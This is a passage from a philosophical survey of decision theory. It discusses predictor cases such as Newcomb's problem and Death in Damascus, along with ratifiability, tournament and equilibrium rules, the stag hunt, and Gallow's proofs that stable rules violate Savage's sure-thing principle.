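If the predictor is reliable enough, C is the only ratifiable act, but it would be absurd to settle for a dollar. Pruss supports this with a variant in which the predictor lowers A's payoffs to $51 and B's to $50 if he predicted A or B, and everything else stays the same. In the variant, A is ratifiable and clearly better than C. But the change made A and B worse and left C as it was, so if C isn't the right choice afterwards, it can't have been before. In the original case with a perfect predictor, the improvement rule favours A over C (100 against 1) and A over B (−40 against −60).

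Schwarz can avoid this example by looking, as Arntzenius does, for the best equilibrium instead of the best ratifiable act. The best equilibrium gives box A a probability of 60% and box B 40%, with each worth $120, so it excludes C. It doesn't determine whether to take A or B.

Pruss's other puzzle depends on that choice. Box A contains $60 if the predictor expected B and $10 otherwise. Box B contains $50 if he expected A and nothing otherwise. With a perfect predictor, neither act is ratifiable, and the only equilibrium permits both. Pruss thinks the agent should take A. If A contained $50 or nothing, the two boxes would be alike and she should be indifferent, but A contains $10 more than that in each state. The improvement rule also favors A, scoring it −40 against −60 for B, as does evidential decision theory, which scores A at 10 and B at 0.

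## Should a rule rank every pair of options?

When an agent has only two options, a single comparison produces the whole ranking. With three options there are three comparisons, and their results may conflict. A stable rule must still produce a total preorder, so its ranking has to be transitive and compare every pair. Some philosophers give up transitivity, and others give up the requirement to compare every pair.

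### Three boxes in a circle

Gallow describes a choice among three boxes, P, Q and R. If a predictor expected the agent to take P, he put $50 in R. If he expected her to take Q, he put $150 in P, and if he expected her to take R, he put $100 in Q. He left the other boxes empty. Whichever box she takes, there is an 80% chance that he predicted it and a 10% chance that he predicted each of the others. The expected values are:

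| Expected value, in dollars | Given that she takes P | Given that she takes Q | Given that she takes R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Take Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Take R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The improvement rule for two acts scores each act by its expected advantage over the other, supposing that the agent chooses that act. P beats Q by 5 to −110, and Q beats R by 5 to −75. But R beats P by −10 to −25, so the three comparisons form a cycle.

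This can't happen to someone who judges all the boxes by one set of probabilities, because each box then has a single expected value, and ranking the boxes by those values can't produce a cycle. The improvement rule uses different probabilities for each comparison. It compares P with Q using the beliefs she would have if she took P or Q, and Q with R using those she would have if she took Q or R.

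Barnett allows the agent's preferences to run in a circle. *Voting paradox with a single voter* (2020) also concludes that intransitive choices can be justified. But every box is then worse than some other box. Gallow counts an act as rational when it is at least as rational as every other option, and no act in a circle meets that condition.

Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational and is inclined to think them impossible. On his view, preferring P to R involves a robust disposition to trade R for P. Someone who would trade R for Q and then Q for P would thereby trade R for P, so she can't also be robustly disposed to trade P for R. Barnett could answer that a direct swap and a series of swaps are different choices, and that the same person may treat them differently. The first argument seems stronger, since it doesn't depend on a theory of what preferences are.

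### Striking out the weakest reason

Gallow's own method lists the pairwise results from strongest to weakest, measured by the difference between the two scores. In the example, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. The agent works down the list and strikes out any result that would form a cycle with the stronger ones above it. She therefore strikes out the third, which leaves the order P, Q, R. Gallow took the method from Nicolaus Tideman's system for counting elections, which measures strength by the size of the majority.

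If the predictor always leaves $100, the three results tie with a strength of 70, and she could strike out any of them. Gallow considers the different ways of ordering tied results, subject to some consistency conditions, and permits every option that comes first on at least one of them, which here means all three boxes. When some options are not permitted, the agent ranks them by removing the permitted ones and repeating the procedure, which gives her a second tier, then a third, and so on. The resulting ranking is always a total preorder and depends only on V and P.

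But the order of two options can now depend on whether a third is available. If she can take only box P or box R, R ranks above P. If she can also take Q, P ranks above R, although neither P nor R has changed.

Suppose a rule compares any two acts, A and B, using only the four expected values they have on the supposition that the agent chooses A or chooses B, whatever else is available. Podgorski proves in *Tournament Decision Theory* that if the rule also places every act in a single ranking, the comparison can depend only on EV(A given A) and EV(B given B). Evidential decision theory is the only reasonable rule of this kind, so other reasonable rules that compare acts using these four values cannot always place them in a single ranking.

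Newcomb's problem shows why. Take a perfect predictor, count in thousands of dollars, and add an invented third act, waiting:

| Expected value, in thousands | Given take | Given refuse | Given wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 1,001 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Taking and waiting tie, because each is worth 1 whether she takes or waits. Refusing is better than waiting, by 1,000 to 0 if she refuses and by 1,000 to 1 if she waits. If the ranking follows these two comparisons, transitivity places refusing above taking. But taking is better than refusing by 1 whether she takes or refuses. Anyone who wants to take the thousand must therefore give up transitivity or let the ranking of two acts depend on the third. Gallow does the latter. He discards the tie between taking and waiting, which has a strength of zero, and ranks taking first, refusing second and waiting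 third.

An especially bad way to let a third act affect the ranking of two others is to give all the acts equal probability. This extends the improvement rule, which ranks two acts as causal decision theory would for someone equally likely to choose either. Podgorski tests the extension on the traveller whose family lives in Aleppo. With two acts, the row totals are 1,200 for Aleppo and 1,000 for Damascus. The third act is a trip to Babylon, where he would be tortured and killed. If Death foresees that trip, Death goes to Aleppo, so Aleppo would be worth 100 and Damascus 1,000. The totals become 1,300 and 2,000, so adding a journey that nobody should consider puts Damascus first.

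### Tournaments

Podgorski treats a decision as a tournament in which every option is matched against every other. The improvement rule decides each match, and a second rule picks the winners from the results. These winners are the permissible acts. For the second rule, Podgorski mostly uses the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it. Babylon loses both its matches, so it can't affect the result between the other two cities.

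An option that beats every other is the only winner. Podgorski illustrates this with a case of Ahmed's in which the traveller can pay a small fee to let a coin choose between Aleppo and Damascus, and Death can't foresee how the coin will land. Surviving is worth 1,000, dying 0, and the fee costs 1, so using the coin is worth 499. If he uses it, he does worse by 1 than if he had gone straight to either city, which would have been worth 500. If he goes straight to a city, he can expect to die, and he does worse by 499 than if he had used the coin. The coin wins its match against each city because choosing it leaves him worse off by less. As with the safe envelope, causal decision theory never ranks the coin first.

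In the circle of boxes, each option beats one other and loses to one, so the top cycle contains all three, whereas Gallow's method permits only P. When Q becomes available, Gallow's method changes the permitted choice from R to P, even though Q itself is not permitted. Podgorski shows that this cannot happen under the top cycle, because adding an impermissible option never changes which options are permissible. A new option can make an impermissible act permissible only if the new option is itself permissible.

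A case of Hare and Hedden's puts more pressure on both theories. A perfect predictor has filled three crates:

| V, in dollars | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hare and Hedden argue that a causalist must choose C, the only ratifiable act, although it leaves her with nothing. In the tournament, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so all three are permissible. Podgorski concedes that A would not be permissible if A and B were the only crates, and considers this about as bad as the theory's results get.

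Gallow's method ranks C last. A beats C by 1,000, while the other two results have a strength of 1 each, so the agent may strike out either and may choose A or B. Changing one payoff by a dollar makes a large difference. If B pays $1,002 when the predictor expected A, only B is permitted, and she can expect $0 from it. If instead C pays $2 when the predictor expected B, only A is permitted, and she can expect $1,000. The tournament theory is less sensitive because it ignores margins of victory, but for the same reason it can't distinguish A from two crates she expects to be empty. Podgorski acknowledges that the top cycle is usually thought too permissive in picking winners, and leaves open which alternative is best.

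### Ballots from possible selves

These circles resemble a paradox about elections that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Three voters can each rank three candidates consistently, while majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Rachael Briggs, whose argument Podgorski restates, proposed treating a decision rule as a voting rule. The options are the candidates, and the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option.

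The decision modelled on rock, paper, scissors, in which deliberation never settled, has exactly this form. A perfect predictor has arranged the payoffs so that each possible self would rank the acts as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self who chooses A | B | A | C |
| The self who chooses B | C | B | A |
| The self who chooses C | A | C | B |

Briggs shows that no ranking can always satisfy two attractive principles. One is that if no voter ranks A below C and at least one ranks A higher, A ranks above C overall. The other is that the order of A and C depends only on the ballots of the self who chooses A and the self who chooses C. In the table, both of those selves prefer A to C. By the second principle, the remaining ballot doesn't matter, so we can suppose it also places A above C. By the first principle, A then ranks above C. The same reasoning places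 C above B and B above A, so the ranking is circular.

Evidential decision theory satisfies the second principle but violates the first in Newcomb's problem, where both selves would prefer taking the thousand. Causal decision theory satisfies the first as long as the agent gives every act some probability, but it violates the second, because the weight of the third ballot depends on how likely she thinks the third act is. Spencer rejects both principles. He thinks the two-button case refutes the first, since the better choice there does worse in every state, and that Skyrms's shell game refutes the second. So the circle among the boxes comes from consulting only the selves whose acts are being compared, not from a peculiarity of the improvement rule, and a transitive rule has to limit that practice in some cases.

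### The stag hunt

Totality raises a different problem, because there might be good reason to leave two options unranked. The standard example comes from game theory, which studies decisions whose outcome depends on what other agents choose (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*). In a stag hunt, two hunters separately decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is better than a hare, so each hunter should hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if the other won't.

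If a perfect predictor replaces the second hunter, the choice has the same form as the earlier one. Hunting the hare is worth 3 for certain, and hunting the stag is worth 4 if the predictor foresaw it and nothing otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable, but evidential decision theory ranks the stag first and the improvement rule ranks the hare first.

Weatherson (2021), in *Indecisive Decision Theory*, argues that both ratifiable acts are permissible in problems like this, and that a correct theory should neither rank one above the other nor call them tied. He holds that no theory can systematically choose between the two without violating basic principles of dynamic coherence, which concern how choices at different times fit together.

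Schwarz discusses one such principle, that if it is rational to choose a plan, it is rational to carry it out. Schwarz states it for cases where the agent learns nothing relevant along the way, but it is just as appealing when the plan already allows for what she might learn. Suppose that if the predictor foresaw her choosing the hare, there is a 75% chance that he has called off the hunt and will pay her 10 whatever she had planned. If he foresaw her choosing the stag, the hunt goes ahead. She can commit now to an animal in case there is a hunt, or wait until she hears that there is one and choose then.

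| Rule | Committing now | Choosing once the hunt is on |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Hare 8.25, stag 4: hare | Hare 3, stag 4: stag |
| Improvement | Hare 0.75, stag 1: stag | Hare 3, stag 1: hare |

Each rule recommends a plan and then recommends against carrying it out, although she has learned only that the time to act on it has come. The evidential ranking changes because planning to hunt the hare is good news about the payment of 10, and that news has no value once the hunt has begun. The improvement ranking changes because her plan for the hare makes a difference only a quarter of the time, which reduces its advantage from 3 to 0.75.

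A theory that permits either animal on both occasions never reverses itself. Causal decision theory doesn't either if she updates her forecast when she hears the news, though the animal it recommends depends on that forecast. The cautious rule that looks only at each act's worst outcome is also stable, since it favours the hare both times. The example therefore supports Weatherson against the evidential and improvement rules, but it doesn't show that every systematic choice fails.

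### One more dollar

Permitting both acts is different from ranking them as tied. If the units are thousands of dollars, adding one dollar to the hare makes it pay $3,001 whatever the predictor foresaw. If the two acts had been tied, the extra dollar would break the tie and make hunting the stag irrational. But a hunter who goes for the stag still expects $4,000, and would still have been worse off with the hare. If hunting the stag was reasonable before, it is hard to believe that a dollar makes it unreasonable. The same is true of hunting the hare if the dollar is added to the stag instead.

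A rule that gives each act a score must at some point change its recommendation because a payoff changed by a dollar. The improvement rule switches when the hare pays $2,000, and evidential decision theory switches when it pays $4,000. A theory that permits every ratifiable act permits both acts whenever the hare pays between zero and $4,000. Its verdict also changes at $4,000, but that change is easy to explain, because above that amount the hare pays more whatever the predictor foresaw.

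Gallow's impossibility proof assumes a total ranking, and he anticipates this kind of objection in a footnote. He suggests that those who believe in rational incomparability read "A is at least as rational as B" as "A is not less rational than B". Two incomparable acts then rank equally, since neither is less rational than the other. He adds that the reinterpreted relation will be a total preorder as long as the original one is reflexive and transitive.

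The extra dollar shows that this last claim is false. Suppose the three acts are hunting the stag, hunting the $3,000 hare, and hunting the $3,001 hare. Hunting the $3,001 hare is more rational than hunting the $3,000 hare, and neither is comparable with hunting the stag. That ordering is reflexive and transitive. On Gallow's reading, hunting the $3,000 hare is not less rational than hunting the stag, and hunting the stag is not less rational than hunting the $3,001 hare. Transitivity would then require that hunting the $3,000 hare is not less rational than hunting the $3,001 hare, but it is less rational.

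So the new reading makes the ranking total but not transitive. It works only if anything better than one of two incomparable acts is also better than the other, or at least if incomparability behaves like a tie in every other way. Gallow's intended readers believe in incomparability largely because it doesn't behave like a tie.

A defender of stability could instead rank acts only by whether they are permitted. If all three acts are available, the stag and the more valuable hare tie at the top, and the less valuable hare ranks below them. This ranking is a total preorder, and Gallow's sample equilibrium rule produces it. But it places the stag above the less valuable hare, although a hunter choosing between only those two could permissibly pick either. It also ranks the two permitted acts as equally rational, which is the judgement the extra dollar was supposed to undermine. The ranking correctly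 records which acts the rule permits, but Weatherson would deny that it shows how the acts compare.

### When no act passes

A theory can also fail to guide an agent by permitting nothing. Strict ratificationism permits only ratifiable acts, so in Death in Damascus it forbids going to either city and gives the traveller no way to choose between them.

A proposal by Pruss (2025) has the same gap. It permits an act if causal decision theory would permit it given the beliefs the agent would have after choosing it. Pruss motivates it with a choice between two flavours in which the agent will be glad of whichever one he picks, so neither choice seems wrong. His proposal also recommends taking the thousand in Newcomb's problem. Pruss admits that it sometimes permits no option and calls this weird. The result is even stranger if we take literally his definition of a required act as one with no permissible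 alternative. In Death in Damascus, going to each city is then required, but neither is permitted.

The gap is easy to fill but hard to fill well. Podgorski considers a version that permits every act when none is ratifiable, so it permits the traveller whose family lives in Aleppo to go and die alone in Damascus. Spencer describes a version that ranks every ratifiable act above every unratifiable one and orders the acts within each group by evidential expected value. This gives a total preorder from V and P, so it is a stable rule, and it recommends Aleppo for that traveller.

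But like any rule that puts ratifiable acts first, it recommends the ten-cent shell in Skyrms's shell game. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) holds that the rational choice is the third shell, which is not ratifiable, but the agent expects $20 from it. The improvement rule favours the second shell. She expects only $10 from that shell, but she would miss out on $90 by taking it and $180 by taking the third. So people who agree that she should ignore ratifiability here can still disagree about which shell she should take.

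### One standard or several

Most of these rules assume that a single quantity, such as expected value, makes acts rational in every decision. Spencer calls this assumption rational monism and defends the alternative, rational pluralism, on which different quantities make acts rational in different decisions.

Part of Spencer's argument concerns quantities that, like height, rank any two things the same way whatever else they are compared with. Expected value is such a quantity, whether an agent calculates it causally or evidentially. Spencer shows that no such quantity can fit both the judgement that an act which beats every alternative in every state is required and the judgement that a dominated act is sometimes permissible. He thinks the left-handed presses are dominated but permissible when the agent can press either the white or the black button. If the black button is removed, the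 agent can only press white, with the left hand or the right. The right-handed press pays $5 more in both states, so it is required under the first judgement. But the left-handed press would still rank above it on any quantity like height.

A monist can avoid this result with a quantity that depends on which options are available, as Gallow's ranking does. Spencer doubts that anyone could explain why such a complicated quantity should matter. His own explanation starts from the claim that only the realization of value matters fundamentally. Ideally an agent would choose the act with the most actual value, but she often can't know which act that is. Suppose she knows that one of two boxes contains $10 and the other nothing, but not which is which, and that a third contains $9. She should take the $9, although the box with $10 has more actual value. Spencer concludes that an act is rational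 when it maximizes the best quantity that can guide the agent on that occasion.

Spencer scores causal expected value as the best of the quantities that depend only on an agent's beliefs and values. But, as he and Wells argued, it can't always guide her, and when it can't, another quantity takes its place. Spencer is therefore a pluralist about standards, though he holds that there is always a determinate answer about which acts are permissible. In the stag hunt, he thinks a hunter who is more than 75% confident of hunting the stag must hunt it, and one who is less confident must hunt the hare. Weatherson permits either hunter to choose either animal.

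## Why can no stable rule keep the sure-thing principle?

The stable rules differ on whether to take the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem and on whether Aleppo is a better choice than Damascus, but Gallow proves that every plausible one violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom that causal decision theory satisfies. A causalist who wants stable advice therefore has to give up that axiom.

### The businessman and the election

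Savage introduced the principle in 1954 in *Foundations of Statistics*. The revised edition (Savage, 1972) gives the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property. He believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He asks whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and decides that he would. He decides the same for the Democrat. So he buys, although he doesn't know who will win. Savage admits that this reasoning seldom settles a decision, but he could think of almost no other principle of choice that people accept so readily.

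His general statement also covers ties. Suppose a person would definitely prefer one act to another if she knew that some event occurred, and would not prefer the other act if she knew that the event didn't occur. Then she should definitely prefer the first act now, unless she regards the event as virtually impossible.

Savage did not adopt this statement as an axiom, because it mentions knowledge and possibility, which his theory had not defined. His formal postulate, P2, concerns acts that have the same consequences if the event does not occur. For example, one ticket wins a book if it rains tomorrow, another wins a cinema seat, and both pay $10 if it stays dry. Someone who prefers the first ticket should still prefer it if both tickets pay $50 in dry weather instead. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that P2 involves four acts, like the four tickets here, whereas the businessman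 has only two. His story better illustrates dominance, the idea that an act is better if it does better in every state.

### When the choice affects the event

The sure-thing principle fails if the choice can influence the event. Jeffrey argues in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982) that it is acceptable only with a suitable qualification. Pearl retells Jeffrey's counterexample in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016). A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a mayoral election. He thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances.

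Suppose the purchase is worth 5 to him whoever wins, a Democratic mayor would be worth −100 to him, and buying would raise the Democrat's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Once he knows who won, buying is better by 5 either way. Before the election, buying is worth 5 − 60 = −55 and not buying is worth −40, so he shouldn't buy.

Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only when the states are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too much. He follows Gibbard and Harper in excluding only events that the choice causally affects. The principle still applies when the choice is only evidence about the event, as it is for Death's location and for the predictor's deposit in Newcomb's problem.

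Gallow imposes the same causal condition. He illustrates the principle with a bet on whether the world will end tonight. If it ends, no money will change hands, so taking the bet and declining it are equally rational on that supposition. Someone offered the bet can therefore suppose that the world won't end and do whatever is more rational on that supposition.

Let E be an event that the choice between A and B does not causally affect. If A and B are equally rational supposing E is false, then A is at least as rational as B overall if and only if it is at least as rational supposing E is true.

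Gallow also states a weak version of the principle, which applies only when A and B would lead to the same outcome whenever E is false. Both versions apply to the bet. Only the full principle applies when A and B would lead to different outcomes if E is false but are still equally rational, like calling heads and calling tails for the same prize.

Gallow treats the full principle as implying the weak one. This assumes that two acts with the same outcome in every state are equally rational. Under evidential decision theory they may not be, since one act may be better news than the other. But his proofs need the implication only where every act is worth the same fixed amount, and in those cases the acts tie under all the rules.

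### Why causal decision theory satisfies it

Write D(E) for A's lead over B in expected value supposing E is true, and D(not E) for its lead supposing E is false. Causal decision theory weights both acts by the same present probability of E, so

EV(A) − EV(B) = P(E) × D(E) + P(not E) × D(not E)

If the acts tie supposing E is false, the second term is zero. A's overall lead is then P(E) × D(E), which has the same sign as D(E) as long as P(E) is greater than zero. Pearl gives essentially this argument for his causal version of the principle. The argument relies on the weights being the same under both acts.

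Under evidential decision theory, the weights can differ from act to act. In Newcomb's problem, the theory ranks taking the thousand dollars above refusing it both supposing the million is there (1,001,000 to 1,000,000) and supposing it isn't (1,000 to 0), yet it ranks refusing first overall. Pearl notes that the same reversal occurs in Simpson's paradox, where smokers may have a higher chance of success than non-smokers among men and among women, but a lower one in the two groups combined.

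In the causal calculation, when the agent supposes that E is true, she revises all her probabilities, including those for her own acts. If choosing A is evidence for E, then supposing E makes her more confident that she will choose A. The formula holds only with these revised probabilities.

### Acts that are worse than everything else

Stability and the sure-thing principle are compatible on their own. For example, a rule that ranks all acts as tied in every decision is stable and trivially satisfies the principle. To exclude such rules, Gallow makes some assumptions about what a plausible stable rule would be like.

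Two of them concern what he calls uniform domination. B uniformly dominates A if there is a number x such that A is worth less than x in every state and B is worth more than x in every state. With finitely many states, this means that A's best outcome is worse than B's worst. Ordinary domination is weaker because it compares the acts one state at a time. In Newcomb's problem, taking the thousand dominates refusing it, but not uniformly, since refusing it is worth 1,000,000 in one state and taking it is worth only 1,000 in the other.

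Gallow's first assumption is that an act is irrational if every other act uniformly dominates it. Evidentialists can accept this, although they think choosing a dominated act is sometimes rational. Philosophers who permit dominated acts because pairwise comparisons sometimes run in a circle can accept it too, since an act that loses to every other act can't be part of a circle.

The other assumption is that an option is rational only if it would remain rational after the removal of an act that every other act uniformly dominates. This implies the first assumption, because a removed act can't be a rational choice. Causal decision theory violates the second assumption in Three Doors, but Gallow thinks that people who want a stable rule should accept it.

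### Replacing expected amounts with known ones

The remaining assumption is that a rule should not distinguish between prospects like a 50% chance of $100 and a guaranteed $50 for a risk-neutral person whose values are linear in dollars. Gallow doesn't claim that everyone should be risk-neutral.

Gallow applies this idea to whole decisions. Suppose that, instead of facing Newcomb's problem, the agent must choose between two boxes labelled "take" and "refuse". A predictor who is certain to be right has filled them. If he predicted "take", he put $201,000 in that box and $200,000 in the other. If he predicted "refuse", he put $801,000 in "take" and $800,000 in "refuse". These known amounts equal the conditional expected values in Newcomb's problem. Gallow assumes that a stable rule ranks the acts in the same order in both decisions.

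For a risk-neutral agent, a stable rule must therefore rank acts the same way in any two decisions that have the same table of conditional expected values. This is because it must rank the acts in each decision as it ranks them in the same perfect-predictor decision. The rule can't use any information in V and P that is lost when the agent multiplies them.

Evidential decision theory, the improvement rule and the equilibrium rule all meet this condition, because they use only that table. The cautious rule that ranks acts by their worst outcomes does not. In the lopsided Death in Damascus, the worst outcome in either city is death, so the rule ranks the cities as tied. But a perfect-predictor version with the same expected values would guarantee at least 4 in Aleppo and 1 in Damascus, so the rule would rank Aleppo first.

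### Rescaling a column

Gallow's main lemma, which generalises an argument of Weatherson's, is about stable rules that satisfy the weak sure-thing principle and the condition about risk neutrality. Such a rule ranks the acts the same way if we multiply every entry in any one column of the expected-value table by the same positive number and then add the same number to each.

The proof adds a state in which the choice makes no difference. Start with any table for two acts:

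| Expected value | Given A | Given B |
|---|---|---|
| A | x | u |
| B | y | w |

Pick a number α between 0 and 1 and any number β, and consider a new decision with three states. In the state K₀, both acts are worth β. The other two states contain the columns of the original table:

| V | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | β | x | u |
| B | β | y | w |

If the agent chooses A, the probability of K₀ is 1 − α and the probability of K₁ is α. If she chooses B, K₂ is certain:

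| P | Given A | Given B |
|---|---|---|
| K₀ | 1 − α | 0 |
| K₁ | α | 0 |
| K₂ | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying V by P gives the expected values for the new decision:

| Expected value | Given A | Given B |
|---|---|---|
| A | αx + (1 − α)β | u |
| B | αy + (1 − α)β | w |

Her choice is evidence about K₀ but does not cause it, and the acts have the same outcome if K₀ obtains. By the weak principle, the acts therefore rank overall as they rank supposing K₀ does not obtain. On that supposition, choosing A makes K₁ certain and choosing B makes K₂ certain, so the expected values are those of the original table. A stable rule must therefore rank A and B in the same order in the original table and the new one, where every entry in the first column is multiplied by α and then increased by (1 − α)β. Extra acts add rows and columns but do not affect the argument, and the same construction works for any column.

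So far α has to be less than 1. Setting β to zero shows that multiplying a column by any fraction between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking unchanged. The argument works in both directions, so dividing by such a fraction also leaves the ranking unchanged, and the multiplier can therefore be any positive number. Adding a number b to a column preserves the ranking too, because setting α to 1/2 and β to b turns each entry x into (x + b)/2, and doubling the column then gives x + b.

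This proof assumes that the sure-thing principle covers K₀, which is correlated with the choice but not caused by it. Jeffrey's stricter condition would exclude K₀, but a causalist has no obvious reason to. If the choice can't affect whether K₀ obtains, and would make no difference if K₀ did obtain, then K₀ seems irrelevant to what she should do.

### Lopsided problems become symmetric

In Gallow's lopsided Death in Damascus, the expected values of going to Aleppo and to Damascus are 4 and 6 if the traveller goes to Aleppo, and 9 and 1 if he goes to Damascus. Subtracting 4 from the first column and halving it turns (4, 6) into (0, 1). Subtracting 1 from the second and dividing by 8 turns (9, 1) into (1, 0):

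| Expected value, rescaled | Given that he goes to Aleppo | Given that he goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1 | 0 |

The two cities now differ only in name. A rule that ranks every pair of acts, and doesn't favour an act for its name or its place in the table, must rank the two trips as tied. By the lemma, it must also rank them as tied in the original problem, although Death is much more likely to foresee a trip to Damascus than one to Aleppo.

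This is easier to see in a different story with the same expected values. Suppose on some days Death foresees the traveller's destination perfectly and waits for him there. On other days Death has already tossed a fair coin, and the result decides whether the traveller lives or dies, whichever city he is in. The chance that this is a coin day is 80% if he goes to Aleppo and 20% if he goes to Damascus. With survival worth 10 and death 0, a coin day is worth 5 to a risk-neutral traveller. If he goes to Aleppo, his expected value is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, while Damascus would have given him 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. If he goes to Damascus, the same calculation gives 1 for Damascus and 9 for Aleppo.

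On a coin day, it makes no difference where he goes. On any other day, Death is certain to be waiting in whichever city he chooses, and neither city is better than the other. The weak principle therefore requires a tie. But Gallow's improvement rule and evidential decision theory both rank Aleppo first, because going there is evidence of a coin day. On evidential decision theory, this counts in Aleppo's favour because a coin day gives him an even chance of living. On the improvement rule, it counts because he can't have chosen the wrong city on a coin day. The weak principle excludes both reasons because it requires him to disregard coin days.

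Causal decision theory satisfies the principle here without treating the two problems as the same. In the lopsided problem, it assigns the cities equal value when the traveller is 80% confident of going to Aleppo. If he then supposes that it is an ordinary day, he should become less confident that he is going to Aleppo, since most trips there happen on coin days. The probability that it is an ordinary day and he goes to Aleppo is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability that it is an ordinary day and he goes to Damascus is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. On that supposition, he is therefore 50% confident of going to each city, which is where the cities tie in the symmetric problem. This change in his act probabilities compensates for the rescaling, but a stable rule can't take account of it.

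In a choice between two acts, if the entries in a column differ, rescaling can always turn the larger one into 1 and the smaller one into 0. By the lemma, a stable rule that obeys the weak principle can therefore use only which act is better in each column, not by how much. Every self-frustrating decision then becomes the symmetric table above, and every self-reinforcing decision becomes its mirror image, so the rule must rank the two acts as tied in all of them. For example, Amelia must be indifferent between the envelope that will contain $1 if she picks it and the one that will contain $2. Mary must be indifferent between shooting and refraining, however bad a miss would be, as long as shooting still looks worse if she shoots and better if she refrains.

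The equilibrium rule already gives these verdicts, since it permits both acts in each case. When there are only two acts, the weak principle requires a stable rule to be this permissive, even though the permissiveness looked like a weakness.

### The first theorem

The full sure-thing principle sometimes requires a strict preference in a self-frustrating decision, which the lemma rules out. Gallow uses this conflict to prove his first theorem, that no stable rule can satisfy both the full principle and the condition about risk neutrality while also counting an act as irrational whenever every other act uniformly dominates it.

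His example has the following structure. An agent must take one of two boxes, A or B, and exactly one of them contains a dollar. There is a small probability δ, the same whichever box she takes, that someone put the dollar in A without trying to predict her choice. Call this state K₀. Otherwise a perfect predictor put it in the box that she was not going to take:

| V | K₀: no prediction | He predicted A | He predicted B |
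|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

| P | Given that she takes A | Given that she takes B |
|---|---|---|
| K₀: no prediction | δ | δ |
| He predicted A | 1 − δ | 0 |
| He predicted B | 0 | 1 − δ |

The proof requires δ to be greater than zero and less than 1/2, though Gallow doesn't state the upper limit. Suppose that a stable rule meets all the conditions. The contradiction then follows in five steps:

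1. Suppose K₀ obtains. Box A is worth 1 and box B is worth 0, so A uniformly dominates B. Taking B is irrational, and A ranks above B.
2. Suppose K₀ does not obtain. If she takes A, the expected values of A and B are 0 and 1. If she takes B, they are 1 and 0. The table is symmetric, so A and B tie.
3. Her choice does not affect whether K₀ obtains. Since A and B tie if it doesn't, the sure-thing principle requires them to rank overall as they do if it does. So A ranks above B overall.
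4. The overall expected values of A and B are δ and 1 − δ if she takes A, and 1 and 0 if she takes B. Subtracting δ from both entries in the first column gives 0 and 1 − 2δ. Dividing by 1 − 2δ gives 0 and 1.
5. The result is the symmetric table from the second step. By the lemma, the rule must rank A above B there too, but it has already ranked them as tied.

The fourth step requires δ to be less than 1/2. If δ were 1/2, she would have to divide by zero, and if it were larger, by a negative number, which the lemma does not allow. In either case, box B would never have a higher expected value than box A, and the decision would no longer be self-frustrating.

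With δ at 10%, the expected values of A and B are 0.1 and 0.9 if she takes A, and 1 and 0 if she takes B. Apart from K₀, neither box is better, so under the full principle even a slight chance of a dollar that is in A regardless of her choice should break the tie in favor of A. The weak principle, applied through the lemma, prevents a stable rule from breaking the tie this way, because the chance changes only the size of the gap between the boxes in the first column, not which box is ahead.

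The equilibrium rule violates the full principle in this way. Let a be the agent's probability of taking box A. With δ at 10%, A is worth 0.1a + (1 − a) and B is worth 0.9a. The only equilibrium is at a = 5/9, where both boxes are worth 0.5. Both acts have positive probability there, so the rule permits both and ranks them as tied, but the principle requires A to rank first. The small extra chance of a dollar in A raises the equilibrium probability of taking A from 1/2 to 5/9, but the rule's ranking depends only on whether each act's probability is positive, not on how large it is.

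In this example, the improvement rule scores A at −0.8 and B at −1, so it ranks A first, as the full principle requires. But it also ranks the boxes as tied in the symmetric table, so it violates the lemma and therefore the weak principle. Gallow adds that the theories of Skyrms and Joyce violate the full principle too, even though they aren't stable. In their model, deliberation about the boxes moves towards the same equilibrium and ends in the same tie. Causal decision theory avoids this only if it ranks acts by the agent's present beliefs, without requiring her to deliberate to equilibrium first. If she is evenly divided, for instance, A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.45.

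### The second theorem

Gallow's second theorem shows that the equilibrium rule's apparent compromise, giving up the full principle but keeping the weak one, fails for choices among three acts. No stable rule can satisfy the weak principle and the condition about risk neutrality while also letting the agent remove from the menu an act that every other act uniformly dominates. The theorem assumes less about events than the first one does, but more about domination.

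An agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. One of them contains a dollar and the others are empty. Whichever box she takes, it has a 2/6 chance of containing the dollar. The next box in the cycle from A to B to C and back to A has a 3/6 chance, and the remaining box has a 1/6 chance:

| P | Given that she takes A | Given that she takes B | Given that she takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar in A | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
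| Dollar in B | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Dollar in C | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

Since each box pays a dollar in one state and nothing in the others, this table also gives the conditional expected values. Replacing A with B, B with C, and C with A leaves the decision unchanged. If a rule ranked A above B, it would have to rank B above C and C above A, which a transitive ranking can't do. Ranking B above A would lead to a similar cycle. So a stable rule must rank all three boxes as tied.

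If the dollar is in C, boxes A and B are both empty, so they lead to the same outcome. By the weak principle, A and B must then also tie supposing that the dollar is not in C.

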